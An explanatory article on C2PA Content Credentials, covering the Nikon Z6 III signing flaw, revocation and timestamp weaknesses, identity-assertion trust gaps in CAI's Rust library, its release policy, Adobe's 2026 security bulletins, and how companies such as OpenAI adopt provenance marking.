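Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in its multiple-exposure mode and used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported the revocation in September, while Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November.

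Months later, Inspect still showed the signature on Horshack's image as valid. Verifieddit showed it as invalid, but neither site mentioned the revocation.

The original flaw was Nikon's, but its certificates are still accepted because the specification makes revocation checks optional. The specification permits online queries to the certificate authority but forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. C2PA cites privacy as the reason, because an online query can reveal that somebody is checking a file. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists would protect privacy better.

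CAI's code is also part of the problem. Horshack found that the library could check for revocation but that the available tools didn't do so by default. When he forced the check, his images failed, as they should. He filed a request in September 2025 for c2patool to make the check automatic, but the library's `ocsp_fetch` setting was still false by default in August 2026. Users can turn it on in a settings file:

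```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "verify": { "ocsp_fetch": true }
}
```

If they save this as `check.json`, they can use it with `c2patool photo.jpg --settings check.json`.

CAI argues in its documentation that timestamps make such queries unnecessary, since they can show that a signature predates a revocation. This works well when a certificate's key was secure until a known date, but it is less convincing in the Nikon case, where the camera signed false images before Nikon revoked any certificates.

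#### Conflicting validators, altered locations and expired files

The researchers found other images that one validator accepted and another rejected, and some on which validators disagreed about whether AI had made the picture. They attribute these disagreements to missing version information and loose rules in the specification, such as permission to ignore malformed fields. Different trust lists explain some everyday disagreements, including those between Verify and Inspect, but the researchers' consistency goal does not cover disagreements with that cause.

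The researchers also criticise the conformance program for relying largely on companies' own reports, without examining how a product works or reading its source code. C2PA says the program ensures that products create and validate data correctly, but they say certification under version 0.1 was too weak to support that claim.

C2PA lets signers exclude data from the hard binding, partly so that people can remove a sensitive location later. The Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in this exclusion range, so the hard binding didn't protect it. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and Proofmode Verify displayed the false position without detecting the change. Google could also have recorded the position in a signed assertion, and the validator could have marked the displayed location as unprotected. c2patool's normal report contains manifest data, so a location that exists only in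 the photograph's ordinary metadata wouldn't appear there as a signed statement.

The last example is a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later on both Verify and Inspect, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that lasts a year is of limited use to them.

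The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA addresses this with trusted timestamps, but the specification makes them optional. Without one, CAI's library returns Invalid once the certificate has expired, because even the Valid state requires the signature to have been made within the certificate's validity period. A reader could easily suspect tampering on seeing "Invalid", but the detailed codes show whether the certificate expired or the file changed.

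### Who vouches for a named person?

The signing certificate usually identifies a product or company. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) identity assertion, which names a photographer or news agency, needs a separate trust check.

In May 2026, Adobe acknowledged in its security policy that the library did not enforce the trust model for identity assertions signed with X.509 certificates. It accepted any such certificate, so a forger could attach a news agency's name without the agency's involvement. The CAWG specification required a trust check, so the fault was in CAI's code.

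By August, the library had a safeguard for a different kind of identity assertion, in which an outside service vouches for somebody's identity. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains that the library now trusts only services the developer has put on an approved list, which is empty by default. If a service isn't on the list, the library reports only an informational code, `cawg.ica.untrusted_issuer`. The file's overall state can still be Trusted, because that state depends on the C2PA signature. An application that displays the person's name therefore has to check for `cawg.ica.credential_valid` separately.

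The August guidance doesn't announce a fix for X.509 identities. The `verify_trust_list` setting, which is on by default, isn't evidence of one, even though its name suggests the missing check. It was already in the code in April, before Adobe described the gap as open. Until CAI confirms a fix, developers should treat a name backed only by an X.509 identity assertion as unverified, even in a file that c2patool reports as Trusted.

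## Maintenance, security fixes and users

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is responsible for closing gaps like the one in identity checks, and Adobe has a large part in that work. According to CAI's *C2PA Rust SDK*, Adobe and other contributors created the Rust library. Adobe still leads on security, receiving reports of flaws through its public bug bounty program and publishing bulletins about them under its own name. It calls the code the "Content Credentials SDK" in these bulletins, so someone who searches Adobe's site for "c2pa-rs" could easily miss them.

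The Content Authenticity Initiative distributes the Rust library under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. Both let companies use the code in commercial and closed-source products without payment, provided they keep the required notices. The Apache licence also grants rights to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. Some components of the Rust library have other terms, so a company should check the full list before it ships a product. The current JavaScript repository uses the MIT licence, and the Python, iOS and Android libraries use Apache 2.0. If Adobe stopped maintaining the libraries, other developers could legally continue the work, though they would need people who understand the code.

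The project is active but not especially well known. In April 2025, RepositoryStats' *contentauth / c2pa-rs* listed 968 commits, 174 releases, 71 forks and 177 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). A year later, the Python library had 75 stars, the iOS library 15 and the Android library 10. Stars are a poor measure of use, since a company could build the library into an app with millions of users without starring it.

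The Content Authenticity Initiative's changelog for c2patool lists 58 versions between 7 January and 11 June 2026, or one every two to three days on average. About 40 of them have no notes, so the number of releases doesn't show how much c2patool has changed. A script that always installs the newest version will often get a slightly different program from the one it got on its last run.

### Releases before version 1.0

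The library is still in beta, and its version numbers start with 0. For such versions, Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats a change in the middle number, such as from 0.89 to 0.90, as potentially incompatible. The library went from 0.80 in mid-May 2026 to 0.90 by early August, so developers faced many potentially incompatible updates.

CAI adopted a policy in 2026 to make this more predictable. Maintainers now separate changes by whether they would break existing code, according to its *Open-source release process*.

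Compatible changes ship quickly. A maintainer merges the change into the `main` branch and copies it to the `stable` branch. The team then waits about one business day while it tests the other language libraries against the new code. An automated check compares the public interface with that of the last release to catch accidental breaking changes. These releases change only the last part of the version number, as from 0.90.5 to 0.90.6.

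The maintainers hold breaking changes for a scheduled release, which they call a train. They prepare a candidate on the second Monday of every odd-numbered month, test it for at least three business days, and then publish it with a new middle version number. They skip the date if no breaking change is ready. The next scheduled date is 11 January 2027.

The policy seems to have slowed the numbering down. On 25 August the library was still on 0.90, at version 0.90.11.

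The difficult part for developers is that CAI supports only the latest line. Once 0.90 is out, users of 0.89 can expect a fix only in rare cases, such as a serious security flaw that they have no reasonable way to escape by upgrading. Suppose a photo app declares its dependency like this:

```toml
c2pa = "0.89"
```

For an app on the 0.89 line, Cargo will accept 0.89.1 or 0.89.3, but not 0.90. On 11 August, Adobe announced flaws in every version up to 0.90.5 and recommended 0.90.6. To get the fix, the app's developer would have had to move to 0.90 and deal with its breaking changes at the same time. This might take an afternoon for a web service, but it is much harder for a camera maker that updates its firmware once or twice a year.

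The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deprecation policy* sets a minimum of 60 days between announcing a function's deprecation and removing it, rising to 90 days after version 1.0. Before version 1.0, the 60 days are only a best effort, and CAI can cut them short for a serious security problem. Each announcement should come with a replacement and a migration guide. Release trains are about two months apart, so a function deprecated around one train could be gone in the next or the one after. CAI also expects to rework the library's error type, so code that reacts to specific errors is likely to need repeated changes.

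Support also depends on the platform and build configuration, which CAI sorts into tiers 1A, 1B and 2. A change must pass the 1A tests to enter `main` and the tests for all three tiers to enter a release. Adobe accepts security reports only for configurations in those tiers, so developers with unusual hardware should check `docs/support-tiers.md` in the repository before adopting the library. CAI's maintenance commitments do not cover features whose names begin with `unstable_`.

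A developer who embeds the library should therefore plan for an upgrade every two months. Keeping all calls to the library in one small part of the program helps limit the effect of a breaking change to that part. CAI also publishes test builds of each release candidate on GitHub, which developers can try before the final release.

### Security bulletins since May 2026

Adobe's *Security updates available for Content Credentials SDK* (2026), published on 12 May, was the first in a series of bulletins with the same title. Five of them, published up to 25 August, cover 55 flaws. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the newest affected version and the version Adobe recommends instead.

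| Date | Flaws | Highest score | Rust library | c2patool | c2pa-web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 14 | 7.5 | 0.78.2 → 0.80.1 | Not listed | 0.7.0 → 0.7.1 |
| 9 June | 8 | 7.5 | 0.80.1 → 0.85.1 | Not listed | 0.7.1 → 0.8.3 |
| 14 July | 12 | 8.2 | 0.84.0 → 0.85.2 | 0.17.0 → 0.26.65 | 0.7.0 → 0.9.0 |
| 11 August | 15 | 7.5 | 0.90.5 → 0.90.6 | 0.27.5 → 0.27.6 | 0.12.0 → 0.12.1 |
| 25 August | 6 | 7.5 | 0.89.0 → 0.90.11 | 0.26.70 → 0.27.11 | Not listed |

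The scores use CVSS, a common 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. In these bulletins, Adobe labels flaws scoring 7.1 or higher "critical", although under CVSS scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and only those of 9.0 or above are "critical". Adobe stated in all five bulletins that it knew of no attacks using the flaws, and it gave every update priority 3, the least urgent of its three ratings.

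Of the 55 flaws, 42 allow denial of service, which means that a malicious file can crash the program or use up its memory or processing time. All 14 flaws in May were of this kind. The others are more varied:

- File access. In June, Adobe fixed a flaw that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Later bulletins added another file write and three flaws that let an attacker read files.
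- Code execution. The July bulletin from Adobe includes a flaw, scored 7.4, in how the software searches for code to load. It is almost certainly the "DLL hijacking vulnerability" in c2patool's changelog, in which an attacker leaves a malicious library file where a Windows program will look for one.
- Network requests. The flaw with the highest score, 8.2, is a server-side request forgery, also from July. An attacker uses this kind of flaw to make the victim's computer contact an address of the attacker's choice, perhaps one inside a company's private network.
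- Wrong verdicts. On 11 August, Adobe fixed a flaw in certificate validation with a score of only 5.5. For a program whose purpose is to check certificates, this could be worse than a crash, because an operator notices a crash but may act on a false result.

The July bulletin lists c2patool 0.17.0, from May 2025, as the newest affected version, but the changelog puts the fix for the DLL flaw in version 0.26.65, from 9 June 2026. The versions in between were probably vulnerable too, and a security scanner that relied on the bulletin would not flag them. It is safest to treat the recommended version as the minimum.

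None of Adobe's five bulletins lists the Python, C++, Node or mobile libraries, although they all run the Rust code. Users of these libraries have to find out which version of the Rust core their package contains and check it against the bulletins.

An outside researcher known as bau1u reported 39 of the 55 flaws, including all 14 in May. The sudden run of bulletins may therefore reflect one person's persistence more than any decline in the code's quality. That one person reported so many flaws also suggests that few people had examined the code closely before. Later totals will be harder to compare with earlier ones because, since 11 August, Adobe may use one identifier for several similar flaws that it finds itself.

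The updates continued in the autumn. Adobe's bulletin index, *Content Credentials SDK* (2026), lists another from 22 September. 窓の杜's *Adobe、2026年10月のセキュリティ情報* (2026), which covers Adobe's updates of 13 October, has Content Credentials among its topic tags. Security NEXT's *Adobe、9製品で脆弱性を修正* (2026) reports at least ten more flaws in the SDK on 10 November, again with no known attacks. A copy of c2patool last updated in August is therefore out of date.

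### Why a checking program is exposed

A program has to read a manifest before it can decide whether to trust it, so the signature offers no protection while the program is reading it. An attacker can put anything in the file, even data that would fail validation.

An attacker can manipulate many length fields in a manifest store, because each box begins with its own length, set by whoever made the file. Suppose a program reads a box with an 8-byte header. It subtracts 8 from the stated length to find the size of the contents. If an attacker has written a length of 4, the result should be −4, but programs often store sizes as unsigned integers, which can't be negative. With 32 bits, the result wraps round to 4,294,967,292, and the program may then try to reserve about 4 GB of memory for a box that is practically empty.

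This is an integer underflow, one of the most common categories in the bulletins. A program that saves a thumbnail under a name taken from the manifest may also write it outside the intended folder if the name begins with `../`. Rust doesn't stop a program from using a false length or a malicious file name without checking it, but it does prevent many of the memory errors that let attackers take over programs written in C, which probably helps explain why most of the flaws only cause crashes.

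The risk depends on where the library runs. Most of the denial-of-service flaws score 6.2 and the rest score 7.5, only because Adobe classes the first group as local attacks and the second as network attacks. That distinction makes little difference for a website that checks pictures from the public, since anybody can upload a malicious file. Its operator should probably treat the flaws scored 6.2 as if they scored 7.5.

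Under the project's security policy, Adobe generally rejects reports of crashes caused by very large files, because it expects operators to limit file sizes in the applications that use the library. It makes an exception if a small file has an outsized effect, such as a 1 MB picture that makes the library reserve 200 MB of memory.

| Adobe generally accepts | Adobe generally rejects |
|---|---|
| Crashes and undefined behaviour while reading a file | Denial of service through very large inputs |
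| Failure to detect an invalid or untrusted manifest | Weaknesses that come from a documented, non-default setting |
| Ways to make an apparently trusted manifest with invalid credentials | Faulty manifests that the library makes from valid inputs |
| Errors in the cryptographic code | Unsupported platforms and unreleased versions |
| Insecure default settings | Flaws in the C2PA standard itself |

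A report in the right-hand column can still be about a real problem. If the library produces a faulty manifest from good inputs, CAI wants an ordinary bug report. Problems in the standard, like the replaceable timestamps that Golaszewski and colleagues found, go to C2PA. A weakness in the standard can therefore affect every c2patool user without appearing in an Adobe bulletin.

A service that checks files from strangers should limit file size and run the library in a separate process with limited memory, time and file access. If a malicious picture crashes that process, the rest of the service can keep running. The service should also restrict which network addresses the library can contact.

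### Who runs the code?

Companies often announce that they "support C2PA", which may mean that a product adds C2PA manifests to its files, that C2PA has certified it under the conformance program, or that it runs CAI's code. None of these implies the others, because any company can write its own software for the public standard.

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, according to its announcement *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026). It later extended them to its ImageGen model and its video generator Sora, which it has since discontinued. OpenAI also reported in the announcement that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product".

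| Claim | Where to look | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adds manifests | A file fresh from the product, read with c2patool | Yes, for images and exported PDFs |
| Has certification | C2PA's list of conforming products | Yes, as announced in May 2026 |
| Runs CAI code | A company statement, or the software name in the manifest | Unknown; OpenAI doesn't name its signing software |

Even OpenAI's coverage is incomplete. Its help page excludes API models that the company plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. Audio from OpenAI's tools has SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, but no manifest. Images have both, because the watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the manifest.

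Certification can make other companies more willing to recognise OpenAI's signature, but it doesn't oblige a social network to keep the manifest when somebody uploads the picture. OpenAI therefore gives it too much credit in arguing that provenance has to survive beyond the first platform and that "conformance makes that possible". In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that uploads can strip the metadata and says it added the watermark for that reason.

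OpenAI also has a public site that checks files for OpenAI's manifests and watermarks. A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but AI may not have made the whole picture, since a user may have uploaded a photograph for a small edit. The source type in the manifest can help distinguish these cases. A negative result doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source.

Membership of C2PA is much weaker evidence. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all members, but that doesn't establish what their image generators write into files. The altered-location test showed that Google's Pixel 10 Pro signs photographs, which isn't evidence about Google's image models.

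The most direct way to test whether Adobe Firefly, or a generator from Microsoft, Google, Stability AI, Amazon or Black Forest Labs, adds a C2PA manifest is to download an original image and run c2patool on it. Finding a manifest confirms that the product adds one with that export method, but a missing manifest is less conclusive because another export method might include it. C2PA's list of conforming products shows which products are certified.

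It is harder to find out whether the generator runs CAI code. A manifest that names c2pa-rs, as the library's manifests do by default, is good evidence. But a company can put its own product name there instead, as the lighthouse service did with "Example Image Service". A manifest that names only the company's product could therefore come from CAI's library, another supplier's or one written in-house.

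The clearest documented uses of CAI code are smaller, such as the watermark study by Nemecek and colleagues and the third-party PHP library. They show that outsiders can build on the code, but they don't show how many of the world's AI images were signed with it.

Legal duties to mark AI output give companies another reason to adopt such tools. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act. It has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI output, as have several other major providers. But OpenAI marks that text with a watermark and doesn't attach a manifest, so pressure to label AI output won't always lead a company to adopt C2PA.
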